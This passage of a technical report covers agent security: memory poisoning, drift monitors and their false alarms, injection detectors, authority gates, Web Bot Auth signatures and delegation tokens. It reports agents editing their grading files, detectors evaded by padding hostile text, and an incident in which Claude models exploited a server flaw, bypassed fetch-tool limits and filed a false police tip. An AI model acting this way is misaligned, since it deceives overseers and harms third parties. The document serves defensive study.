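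*MemoryDojo* (2026) tests how such notes spread. It puts hostile text in one tool result, then checks whether the agent stores the text and acts on it in later sessions. Some of its test sequences switch between kinds of work, such as banking and travel, while the agent keeps the same memory.

A harmful note is hard to identify just by reading an agent's memory. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves five memories before it books a flight. One that looks suspicious is harmless, while another that looks routine contains an attacker's payment address, and the agent sends the user's credentials there.

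Their method measures a memory's effect by replaying the task from the same point with an edited version of that memory. A language model edits the memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction but keep the useful facts. The researchers then compare the two runs to see whether the agent's next action changed, whether an attack or rule violation disappeared, and whether the task now succeeded.

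Five memories require five replays at every step, which is too slow while an agent is working. DriftGuard therefore runs the replays in advance and uses the results to train a smaller check that estimates each memory's risk before the agent acts. The estimate depends on the training data, so a new kind of harmful memory might get a low score.

A company can be stricter with learned skills than with notes, because the runtime can refuse to load a skill the agent has written until someone approves its digest. The agent must then wait for approval before it can use what it has learned.

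### Behavioural baselines and false alarms

A behavioural monitor compares an agent's recent actions with a baseline. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests setting the baseline by running the agent repeatedly on each type of task and recording how much its actions vary. The monitor then summarises the live agent's actions over successive periods and flags large differences from the baseline.

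Suppose that during testing, 60% of the deployment agent's tool calls read files, 30% ran tests and 10% released code. Last week, the figures were 70%, 10% and 20%. One simple measure of the difference is half the sum of the changes:

½(0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.20.

If this measure rarely exceeded 0.08 during testing, the company should investigate. The agent may have stored a note about skipping tests, or there may have been an unusual number of small, urgent repairs that week.

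False alarms are a serious problem because drift is usually rare. Suppose the company runs 10,000 sessions and five of them have drifted. If the monitor detects 99% of drifted sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 105 sessions, of which only about five have drifted.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted sessions | 4.95 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Unchanged sessions | 99.95 | 9,895.05 | 9,995 |
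| All sessions | 104.90 | 9,895.10 | 10,000 |

Only about 5 of the 105 alarms are true. In general, if *π* is the proportion of sessions that have drifted, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the proportion of alarms that are true is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Here, only 4.7% of the alarms are true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.05%. A second test with the same error rates would leave about six alarms, five of them true, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, and tests that look at the same actions often don't. Checking the digests of the flagged sessions is a better second step, though it can't rule out a changed model or a harmful memory.

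Real detectors perform worse than this example. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for signs of prompt injection in an agent's tool calls. One of them ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one at the threshold the researchers set in training. Adding 1,200 characters to the hostile text also cut its detection rate from 77% to 3%, although the researchers didn't test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

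Approved updates can also set off these alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from this detector to imitate an agent with entirely new tools, it flagged 66% of harmless sessions, up from 19%. None of the detectors they trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another.

They also tested a monitor released by Meta that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's goal. It needed no training on either benchmark and ranked sessions well on both. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, about a third of its alarms would be true on one benchmark but only about 5% on the other.

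A company should therefore be cautious about letting a behavioural alarm stop an agent automatically. In the example with 10,000 sessions, automatic stops would interrupt about 100 unchanged sessions to stop five drifted ones. A mismatched digest is much stronger grounds for refusal, because it proves that a file differs from the approved one.

### How long a change goes unseen

If the company checks the agent at regular intervals of *T*, and a change happens at a random moment, the next check comes after *T*/2 on average. If each check has a probability *p* of detecting the change, there will be (1 − *p*)/*p* missed checks on average, and each adds another *T*. The average time before detection is

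*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p* = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

The formula assumes that a miss on one check does not make a miss on the next more likely. The last column below uses a detection rate of one in three, about what Mei and colleagues found for short answers when a tenth of them came from the previous release.

| Time between checks | Exact check, average delay | Exact check, longest delay | Check that detects one change in three, average delay |
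|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2.5 hours |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 2.5 days |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 1 week | 17.5 days |

Frequent file checks take little computation, but frequent statistical tests produce more false alarms. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about four false alarms a year if the company runs it daily, and about 88 if it runs it hourly. The company can raise the alarm threshold, but then the test misses more real changes. In their study of log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if the result was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

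Confirming a change also takes time. In their study of tied tokens, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change as lasting only if it persisted for at least four days. They cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, even though the faults affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

Regular checks can also miss a change that someone quickly reverses. If an intruder alters the deployment agent's prompt for two minutes and then restores it, a check every ten minutes has a 20% chance of catching the change. An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid the check. The company can check at random times instead, and it can have the host report every change to the prompt file. It can also compare the prompt in use with the approved one immediately before each important action, such as a release.

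### Approved updates

When the company approves an update to an agent, it has to change the behavioural baseline as well as the reference values. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing an agent's randomness setting made a failure detector less accurate. Building a new baseline from the changed agent's runs restored the accuracy.

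The company should build the new baseline from test runs of the approved version. If it uses the live agent's recent behavior instead, an unapproved change can become part of the baseline, and the monitor will then treat the drifted agent as normal. A continuously updated baseline can also miss slow drift, because each small change is compared with a baseline that already includes the earlier ones.

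### Letting an agent learn without giving it more authority

Approving every change is impractical for an agent that learns as it works. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) proposes fixing the agent's authority and letting the rest change. The agent's purpose, prohibitions and maximum permissions go in a record, and the system recomputes the record's digest every time the agent starts. The record excludes the agent's memory, weights, skills and tool versions, so these can change without affecting the digest.

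Every action passes through a gate that the agent can't modify. The gate classifies an action by its effect, such as changing a test file or reading a secret, and not by the name the agent gives it. It also checks combinations of effects, so it can block a program that sends a secret over the network even if the agent has permission to read the secret and to use the network. The agent may tighten its own limits, but only a change signed by the operator can widen them.

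Qin and colleagues prove that, however badly the agent learns, the probability that it ever exceeds its authority is at most

*δ*_gate + *δ*_bypass + *δ*_digest.

These terms are the probabilities that the gate misjudges an effect, that someone bypasses the gate, and that someone substitutes a different record with the same digest. The proof therefore depends on the gate judging effects correctly, which the researchers acknowledge is impossible to guarantee in general for agents that can run any program.

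The idea was tested on software repair with two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. When repeatedly told that their work was still failing, the agents tried to edit the files used to grade them in 27% of runs with Mistral and 31% with Qwen. On each model's worst task, this happened in all 12 runs. With the gate in place, none of these edits went through.

The researchers also tried to deceive the gate in 32 ways, including misleading labels and links to forbidden files. A simple filter based on names let 75% of the attempts through. A version that worked out which file each path led to let 25% through, and one that also traced the files opened during execution stopped them all. The last result is encouraging, but 32 attempts are too few to show that no other method would get past this version.

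The signed record could allow the deployment agent to learn which tests are slow but never to change their results. If the gateway receives the record's digest in trustworthy evidence, such as a hardware-signed report, it can confirm that the agent's authority has not grown. The gateway still can't tell whether the agent will use that authority as it did when the company tested it. An agent that has learned a bad habit could release version 3.9, which has a known flaw, without exceeding its permissions.

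## Agents that arrive from unknown organisations

The company that owns the deployment agent also owns the production gateway and the issuer, so it can choose which keys to trust and which software to approve. It has no such control over the agents that visit its online shop to ask for prices, fill baskets and place orders. It has never dealt with most of their operators, and it has no registration entries for the agents, no reference values for their software and no way to cancel their sessions.

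Remote attestation would not help the shop much, because a genuine report would show only the digest of a stranger's program, which nobody at the company has reviewed. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) has the more modest goal of letting a website recognise a party it has dealt with before. The protocol is known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

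### Browser names and address lists

Many agents identify themselves in the User-Agent header, a line of text in which browsers and other programs give their name and version. A program can put any text there, so a scraper can use the name of a well-known search engine's crawler. A legitimate agent that controls a copy of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may also present itself as an ordinary browser so that pages display properly.

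Some operators also publish the internet addresses their agents use. These are harder to fake, because the website sends its reply to the address in the request. But many agents run on rented cloud machines whose addresses belong to the cloud provider, and little connects an operator's published list to the customer renting those addresses. Meunier and Major note that an operator can buy its own addresses, but this is expensive, takes specialist knowledge and may bring a bad reputation left by an earlier owner.

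Giving each website a separate secret key would identify the agent better, but an agent that visits 10,000 sites would need 10,000 keys. Somebody would have to arrange each key in advance, and any of them could leak.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Suppose a firm called Acme runs a shopping agent for its customers, and the agent requests a product page from the company's shop.

1. Acme creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its website, `https://agents.acme.example`.
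2. The agent's program signs the request. The signature must cover at least the shop's host name and Acme's address, along with the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
3. The program adds three headers to the request. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers and Acme's address.
4. The shop fetches Acme's directory over an encrypted connection, or uses a recent copy. It finds the key that the request refers to and checks the signature.
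5. If the signature is valid, the shop records the request under the directory's address and applies its own rules, such as a limit of 100 pages a minute.

Acme and the shop don't need any earlier contact. Acme can also replace its key without losing its reputation, because the shop recognises Acme by the directory's address rather than by the key.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from Acme's directory signed the covered parts of the request. It does not show who controls Acme, whether the agent is harmless or whether a customer wanted the purchase. It identifies Acme's service as a whole, not one running copy of the agent, and gives no information about the model or prompt.

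An operator that misbehaves can abandon its address and register another domain, and the protocol is not meant to prevent this. Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. The shop can therefore use it to give known agents better treatment, but a list of blocked addresses will stop only operators who care about keeping their name.

### Weak points in the checks

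The smallest signature the protocol allows covers much less than the deployment agent's signed request did. It leaves out the method, path and body, so anyone who captures it can send the shop a different request under Acme's name until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of at most 24 hours, which is far too long for a signature that covers so little. Acme can also sign the method, path and a digest of the body. The protocol does not require the digest because most automated requests only read pages and have no body.

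Unique numbers are optional too. According to *web-bot-auth*, a blog's guide to the protocol, Cloudflare does not check them and recommends signatures that expire after about a minute. That limit is reasonable for reading a page, but someone who steals a signed order could still resend it several times within the minute.

A website can also attribute a request to the wrong operator if it looks up keys by their digest alone. Suppose an attacker publishes a key in its own directory and sends the shop an ordinary signed request, so the shop stores the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but gives Acme's address. The shop finds the stored key, accepts the signature and attributes the request to Acme. Acme cannot stop this by changing its keys, because the shop never consults Acme's directory. To prevent it, the shop has to store each key with the address it came from.

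If a thief steals Acme's key, Acme can only remove it from the directory and wait for websites' saved copies to expire. The draft's example directory lets websites keep a copy for 24 hours. A shop that fetched the directory at 08:59, one minute before Acme removed the key, could accept the thief's signatures until 08:59 the next day. Short-lived signatures do not help, because the thief can make new ones.

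The shop must also distinguish between a directory that no longer contains a key and one that it cannot reach. A missing key is evidence that Acme has withdrawn it. An unreachable directory may only mean that Acme's server is down, and if the shop discarded its stored keys whenever this happened, one failure would cut off all of Acme's agents. Meunier and Major advise websites to treat requests as unverified, rather than invalid, when the directory cannot be reached.

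Fetching directories creates a risk for the shop because strangers choose the addresses. An attacker could give the address of a machine inside the shop's network and use the shop's server to reach it. The shop should refuse internal addresses and limit the size of the directories it accepts and the time it waits for each one.

### Status and use in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is still a draft, which Meunier and Major intend to become a standard. The IETF's working group published its first version of the draft on 1 September 2026, and that version expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it. The group is behind schedule, since *web-bot-auth* gives a target of 30 April 2026 for sending finished specifications to the IETF's reviewers.

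OpenAI already signs the web requests of ChatGPT's agent, and Amazon offers signing in AgentCore Browser, a service that runs browsers for other companies' agents. Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon's web firewall can check signatures for the websites they protect, so a small shop does not have to write its own software. Most web requests still have no signature, and a website cannot tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, an honest agent or an attacker.

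### Registries and shared certificate authorities

A key directory does not show the shop what an agent is for. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Amazon, proposes a card on which an operator lists its agent's identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. The operator writes the card, so its contents are only claims, but the shop can compare them with the agent's behaviour. If Acme's card lists a rate of one request a second and the agent sends fifty, the shop has good reason to slow it down.

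A registry is a list of such agents. A good one contains the addresses of their directories instead of copies of their keys, so a website still gets each key from the operator. The registry's keeper vouches for whatever it checks before adding an entry, which could be a company's legal identity and record of good behaviour or just a working email address. The website therefore needs to know the rules for entry.

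Organisations that already work together can go further and accept each other's certificate authorities. SPIFFE supports this through federation, in which two organisations exchange the public keys needed to check each other's credentials. If the company federates with its delivery firm, the shop can recognise the firm's parcel-tracking agent by name, because the firm vouches for the agent and the company trusts the firm's checks. Each authority must be able to vouch only for its own organisation's agents, a rule that worked in Nguyen and Husain's experiment.

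Federation suits a few dozen partners better than the open web. If *n* organisations each make an agreement with every other, they need

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

agreements. Eight organisations need 28, while 1,000 need 499,500. A central body could reduce this to one agreement for each member, but every member would then depend on that body's judgement.

### Agent payment schemes

Shops care most about identity when an agent tries to pay. Card networks already have contracts with banks and shops, so they can vouch for an agent to a shop that has never heard of its operator.

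Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses HTTP signatures much as Web Bot Auth does. The main difference is that Visa approves the agents, and the merchant checks their signatures against keys Visa lists. Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers agents and gives each one a substitute card number tied to that agent and the customer's consent, so the agent never needs the real number.

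Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, focuses on what the customer agreed to. In its original design, the merchant signs the contents and price of a basket, and the customer approves it with a key on her own device. If she will be away, she can sign her conditions in advance, such as "running shoes, size 42, under €120". The shop or the bank can then refuse an order for €140. The conditions do not guarantee a good choice, so a hostile product page could still steer the agent to a poor pair at €119.

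The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, develops the standards behind passkeys, which replace passwords with private keys on a person's devices. NIST reported in August 2026 that the group was looking at ways to give agents authenticators tied to their users' identities, but that the work was at an early stage.

| Arrangement | Who vouches | What they vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Whoever controls the web address | This key signs for this address |
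| Registry | The registry's keeper | The operator met the rules for entry |
| Federation | The partner organisation | This agent is one of its own |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | The card network | It has accepted this agent for payments |
| Google's payment protocol | The customer, and the merchant for the basket | The purchase or conditions that the customer approved |
| FIDO's planned authenticators | Not yet settled | A link between an agent and its user |

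None of these arrangements requires evidence of which model or system prompt is behind a request. A card network could make attestation a condition of membership, and it is better placed to do so than a single shop.

### Agents that use a person's password

All of these schemes need the operator's cooperation. Many people instead give an agent their own password, and the agent logs in as them. NIST considers consumer agents a greater challenge than agents inside a company, because the service has little or no control over how consumer agents identify themselves and may struggle to distinguish them from people.

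| How the agent reaches the account | What the shop can detect | What it cannot determine |
|---|---|---|
| It signs its requests and has its own token | The operator's service and the customer who approved the access | Whether she wanted this particular purchase |
| It logs in with her password from a cloud server | An unfamiliar address or browser, and perhaps inhuman speed | Whether she lent the password or someone stole it |
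| It works in her own browser after she has logged in | Little except the timing and pattern of clicks | Whether she or the agent clicked "buy" |

The last case is the most difficult because the address, the browser and the login are all hers, and an agent can add pauses to its clicks. A shop that blocks anything unusual will also block some people. For example, customers who use a screen reader or voice control may move through pages in ways that look automated, and Flanagan mentions disability as one reason for using an agent.

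Passkeys solve only part of the problem. An agent on a cloud server cannot use a passkey locked in the customer's phone. But once she has logged in, her browser holds a session cookie, a bearer token that keeps her logged in, and an agent in that browser can use it. The shop can ask for the passkey again before an expensive order or a change of delivery address. This shows that she took part in that step, but she may not have read what she approved.

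Shared passwords also make disputed purchases harder to resolve, because the shop's records contain only the customer's name. NIST warns that this matters most in areas such as finance and health, where a service may later have to prove who carried out a transaction. An agent that signs its requests while using the customer's password would at least add its operator's name to the log. NIST proposes making the secure method easier than sharing passwords, since people will otherwise keep sharing them. A shop can help by offering agents a limited login that can fill a basket but not change the account's password.

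### The false police tip of July 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude models had acted improperly on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The models had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites
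- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's fetch tool

Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact, and it notified each agency involved.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe the killer. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

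The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records.

If Anthropic's test system had signed every request under Web Bot Auth and the police website had checked the signatures, they would have shown on 18 July that the tip came from an automated system and which web address it was linked to. The police could have contacted the operator that day and searched for anything else from the same source. They could also have set the website in advance to refuse tips from agents, which would have blocked this one automatically.

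Without such a rule, the false tip would have passed every check, because a signature shows where a message came from and this one did come from Claude. The signature would not have shown that the request was part of a test, or that the model had seen nothing. Unless it covered a digest of the body, it would not have covered the tip's wording either.

Signing would have made little difference to the other three kinds of action. A server with a flaw that lets visitors run commands is just as vulnerable to a signed command. A website that charges for its data has to enforce payment whoever makes the request. The limits on the fetch tool were Anthropic's own, so websites' checks did not enforce them.

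Signatures are also easy to lose in cases like these. If only the agent's browser tool signs requests, any request the model sends from a command line arrives unsigned. An operator can avoid this by sending all of an agent's traffic through a proxy that adds the signature and blocks everything else. The proxy could also block form submissions, which would have stopped the tip before it left Anthropic's network. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic took a stricter measure, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

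### What identification reveals about users

Identifying agents can expose the people who use them. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. An airline that saw only her visit to its website would learn much less. If several services can link her agent's requests, they can piece together her health, budget and plans, even if none of them has her name.

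Web Bot Auth identifies the operator instead of the user. Meunier and Major advise that a key represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person could be used to track that person. If a million customers use Acme's agent and all their requests have the same kind of signature, a website can tell from the signature only that a request came from one of those customers.

Signing requests under Web Bot Auth works well for customers of large providers, but not for someone who runs an agent at home and publishes its key on a personal website, since every signed request then points to the same person. Changing the key does not help, because websites still recognise the address where it is published. She can leave her requests unsigned, but then she loses whatever advantages signed agents get. Anonymous credentials would protect her better. An issuer confirms that an agent meets some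 condition, and the agent can prove this to a website without revealing which agent it is. The IETF already has a standard for this, Privacy Pass, but Web Bot Auth does not cover anonymous authentication.

Even a shared signature does not hide what the agent writes in its requests. If Acme's agent includes the customer's medical condition in every search, the airline learns it no matter which key signed the request. Acme has to limit what its agent discloses, and the airline should ask only for what it needs to sell a ticket.

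### Who controls the lists of accepted agents

Whoever decides which agents are acceptable could shut out competitors. A small shop probably won't judge thousands of operators itself, but will use the default settings of the company that filters its traffic. If that company serves millions of websites, a new agent missing from its list may be blocked from much of the web. Some of the companies that write the drafts and check the signatures also sell services to agent developers or run their own agents.

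Any operator with a domain can publish keys without anyone's permission, and any website can check them without consulting a list. The IETF group wants to avoid new choke points for programs that are not browsers, and the draft gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests worse than signed ones. Lists are still useful, because a shop learns almost nothing about how an agent will behave from a valid signature from an unknown address.

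That reply is right about the protocol, but the power to exclude agents comes from how websites use it. A developer can follow every rule in the draft and still be refused everywhere for being unknown, which leaves no way to build a reputation. Filtering companies could let unknown signed agents in at a low rate and raise the limit for those that behave well. They could also publish their entry rules and let refused operators appeal. A registry can be just a list of addresses, so a website could combine several or edit one to suit its needs.

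Payment schemes leave less room for choice, because a shop that wants card payments from agents has to accept the card network's decision about which agents may pay. A developer whom the network refuses cannot get around this by publishing a key. Networks have good reason to be strict, since fraud costs them and their banks money. But an agent they refuse is not much use for shopping, even if it can read every shop's prices.

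## From a verified session to an accepted request

Suppose every check on the deployment agent has passed. Its credential is valid, its signature is fresh, session 4127 is live, and an attestation report shows the approved image and prompt. The production gateway still has to decide whether to carry out the request.

### Why identity is not authority

The case for a separate decision runs as follows.

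1. The checks establish facts about the sender, namely who vouches for it, which key it holds, which run it belongs to and what software it runs.
2. An agent's request also depends on the task someone gave it and the text it has read, which these checks do not cover.
3. A proper request and an improper one can therefore arrive with exactly the same evidence.
4. A gateway that considers only this evidence must treat the two alike, so it will either accept the improper request or refuse the proper one.

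The second premise fails for an agent so restricted that everything it can request is acceptable. If a credential works only for releasing version 4.2, the gateway has little else to check. But someone had to approve that release before issuing the credential, so the authority comes from that approval, not from the agent's name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a model's choice of action as a proposal that another part of the system must check.

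An agent can exceed its task even when no attacker is involved. Suppose session 4127 finds that version 4.2 fails its tests because of an old database setting, and asks the gateway to change that setting in production. Ordinary OAuth permissions often allow this. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission such as `files.read` does not specify a purpose, a set of documents, a number of uses or an end to the task. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token include such details, so the gateway can catch the database change by comparing it with the task on record. Identity checks still help, because the company can use them to confirm that the request came from its own agent's poor judgement and to find the session to stop.

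An agent can overreach through a series of steps that are each acceptable. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email, but does not forbid emailing confidential documents to an outsider. Catching this requires a record of what the session has already done, but the document store may have a record only of the reading, and the mail server only of the sending.

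An attacker who misleads an agent with hostile text uses authority that belongs to someone else. An outsider who cannot release software might plant an instruction in a bug report read by an agent that can. Surapani and colleagues therefore describe prompt injection as a way around authorization. They propose recording who passed authority to whom and where each piece of text came from, then checking both records whenever an agent calls a tool. For example, the gateway could require the version number to come from an engineer's release ticket.

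The agent's runtime would have to track these origins, which is difficult once a model has combined several documents in one answer. Attestation helps detect an altered program, which could label the bug report as a ticket. Identity checks alone do little against prompt injection. In Nguyen and Husain's experiment, about half the injections succeeded with or without them.

A caller with fewer permissions can also use the agent to do something the caller isn't allowed to do. Suppose a tester's agent is allowed to read test results but not to release code, and it asks the deployment agent to release version 4.2. If the deployment agent complies, the gateway receives valid evidence about the deployment agent, which is allowed to release code. The computer scientist Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in 1988.

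The gateway can prevent this by allowing only actions that both the caller and the agent are permitted to take, provided it identifies the caller from a signed token and not from text the agent wrote. This rule is sometimes too strict. A company may want a junior engineer to use the agent to start a release she could not carry out by hand, which requires an explicit rule. In Nguyen and Husain's experiment, permission rules were the only check that had much effect on orders from an outside organisation.

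### Delegation by token exchange

Delegation passes limited authority from a person or agent to another agent. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish it from impersonation, in which the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the person. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both. The deployment agent could get its authority like this:

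1. An engineer logs in to the company's authorization server and approves access to releases of the online shop. The server issues a token that identifies her.
2. The deployment agent sends the server this token and its own credential. It asks for permission to release version 4.2 and read its test results.
3. The server checks that she may do both and that the agent may act for her. It then issues a new token that names her in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field.
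4. The agent starts a subagent to examine the test results. The subagent exchanges the agent's token, again with its own credential, for one that allows only reading.

| | Engineer's token | Agent's token | Subagent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The engineer | The engineer | The engineer |
| Current actor | None | Deployment agent | Test subagent |
| Earlier actor | None | None | Deployment agent |
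| Permission | Manage releases of the shop | Release version 4.2 and read its test results | Read version 4.2's test results |
| Expiry | 15:00 | 14:10 | 14:05 |

If *A*₀, *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the sets of actions that the three tokens allow, safe delegation requires

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀.

Token exchange makes this possible but does not guarantee it, because the standard leaves the new token's permissions to the server's policy. *Bounded Agents* distinguishes recording a chain of delegation from narrowing it. An agent should also request a separate token for each service, because a token with two permissions for two services allows both permissions at both services, which may be more than anyone intended.

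Jones and colleagues make the names of earlier actors in the chain "informational only", so services must not base decisions on them. A gateway that follows the standard considers only the person, the current actor and the permissions. If the company wants to block releases that pass through its public support chatbot, the authorization server has to refuse the exchange. The standard also creates no lasting link between old and new tokens, so cancelling the engineer's token does not cancel the subagent's unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on.

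*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which the user authorizes the agent more directly, by signing a delegation token. There is also an ordinary identity token for the user and another for the agent. The delegation token refers to these two, for example by their digests, and sets out the agent's limits and an expiry time or a way to revoke the token. A service that checks all three tokens has the user's signature as evidence that she authorized the agent.

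South and colleagues also distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks and limiting the resources it can reach. Task limits are closer to what people mean, but a conventional program can't easily enforce "prepare the report". A list of permitted folders is easy to enforce, and it still holds if someone deceives the model. South and colleagues recommend letting users write instructions in ordinary language, having a language model turn them into resource rules, and asking the user to review the result. They leave testing how reliable that translation is to future work. For the deployment agent, limiting access to resources isn't enough, because it needs the same gateway for good and bad releases, so the company has to include the version in the rule.

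### Transaction tokens inside the gateway

The production gateway may consist of several services, such as one that receives requests, one that fetches the release and one that copies it to servers. If these services pass the agent's access token to one another, a compromised service could use it to start a different release. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a replacement token that covers only one transaction.

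The receiving service sends the agent's access token to a central token service and gets back a signed transaction token. This token contains a unique number, the name of the person or workload behind the request, and fixed details such as "release, shop, version 4.2". Every later service checks the token and passes it on unchanged. A compromised service in the middle cannot change 4.2 to 3.9 without invalidating the signature.

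The token service must not grant wider permissions than the original token, and it must refuse if it cannot determine those permissions. Transaction tokens should last minutes at most. They do not prevent replay by themselves, so each service has to keep a record of used transaction numbers. They also do not prove which service is calling. A transaction token may outlast the access token it replaced, so the company should make transaction tokens for releases very short-lived.

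In August 2026, the draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues had the consensus of the IETF working group, which aimed to submit it to the IETF's reviewers in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft, would adapt the method to agents. The token service would replace the token each time work passes to another agent, updating the information about agents but keeping the original user and actor fixed.

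### What remains unsettled in longer chains

Services do not always agree on what counts as less authority. Permission to read is clearly less than permission to read and write, but "release to all European customers" and "release to 5% of customers worldwide" overlap without either including the other. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) acknowledges that a general ordering of permissions depends on the field where they are used. Each company therefore has to define its own ordering, and two companies' agents may not share the same one.

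Agents can either ask a central server for each narrower token or make their own. Some token formats, including Macaroons and Biscuits, let a holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. This is faster and works across organisations, but in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved. South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, to limit the damage if revocation comes late. *AGENTCAP* (2026) is stricter. For each request, it checks every link from the last agent back to the root and rejects the request if any link has been revoked, which requires the service to have current information about the whole chain.

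Narrower tokens may still allow too much in total. For example, if an agent with €100 to spend gives each of three subagents a token with a €100 limit, every token obeys the narrowing rule, but together the subagents can spend €300. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that a limit in a token is not a running balance. Someone has to keep the balance in one place or divide the money among the subagents before they start.

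Delegation can also branch and rejoin, with two agents sharing one subagent. If the company withdraws one agent's authority, the subagent should keep working for the other. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that removes a single delegation link and keeps the subagent's access as long as another valid path exists. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) raises the question of whether a security alarm about one agent should restrict others in its chain before anyone revokes their credentials. These restrictions could stop an attack early, but one false alarm could halt many unaffected agents.

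Even the names in a chain lack a consistent format, because existing specifications describe actors differently in different kinds of token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format. Transaction tokens do not solve this problem between companies, since each is valid only within one organisation's domain.

### Would proving everything settle the request?

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) separates three kinds of proof that people often treat as one. The distinction first appeared in a July preprint of the paper, which a journal published in September.

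- **Identity binding** ties evidence to a particular agent.
- **Authorization-request binding** ties the evidence to one exact request that satisfies a policy.
- **Runtime execution binding** ties that approval to what the running software then does.

They express the approval itself as four conditions that must all hold:

*R* = correct agent ∧ correct request ∧ correct context ∧ policy satisfied.

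The context includes facts such as the state of the session. Each condition prevents a particular misuse. Without the condition that a proof must match the version being released, for example, someone could use a proof for releasing version 4.2 to release version 3.9.

Their prototype uses a zero-knowledge proof to hide the agent's private attributes, such as its clearance level, from the gateway. On one desktop computer, making a proof took about 352 milliseconds and checking it took about 309, including starting the software each time. The prototype implements agent and request binding, but not context or execution binding, and they tested no delegation chains. The deployment agent gains little from hiding its attributes, because the same company owns the agent, the policy and the gateway.

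The third binding is easier when the receiving service carries out the action itself. If an agent gets approval and then runs a command on its own host, the host may run something else, and proving that it ran the approved command requires attestation or a trustworthy record of execution. The production gateway can release exactly what it checked, provided the request identifies the release by digest rather than a label that someone could move. The gateway should also recheck the task's state just before acting.

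Suppose a hostile bug report prompts an agent to request the release of version 3.9, and all three proofs succeed. The agent is genuine, the request satisfies a policy that allows any previously tested version, and the gateway releases exactly version 3.9. The release is still a mistake. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge that a valid proof can support a wrong decision if the policy does not express what the organisation intended.

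A better policy would allow only the version in the engineer's ticket, so the request for 3.9 would fail. But if an attacker had persuaded the engineer to put 3.9 in the ticket, every proof would succeed again. Even with all three bindings proven, a request can therefore still be wrong in ways the policy doesn't cover.

### A decision table for the deployment agent

The gateway needs its rules in advance because it has milliseconds to respond to most requests. The following table gives workable rules for a request to release software.

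| What the gateway finds | Outcome | What could lead to acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The request has no signature | Refuse | A new, signed request |
| A required part of the runtime has no approved signature | Refuse | Review and signing of the build, then a new launch |
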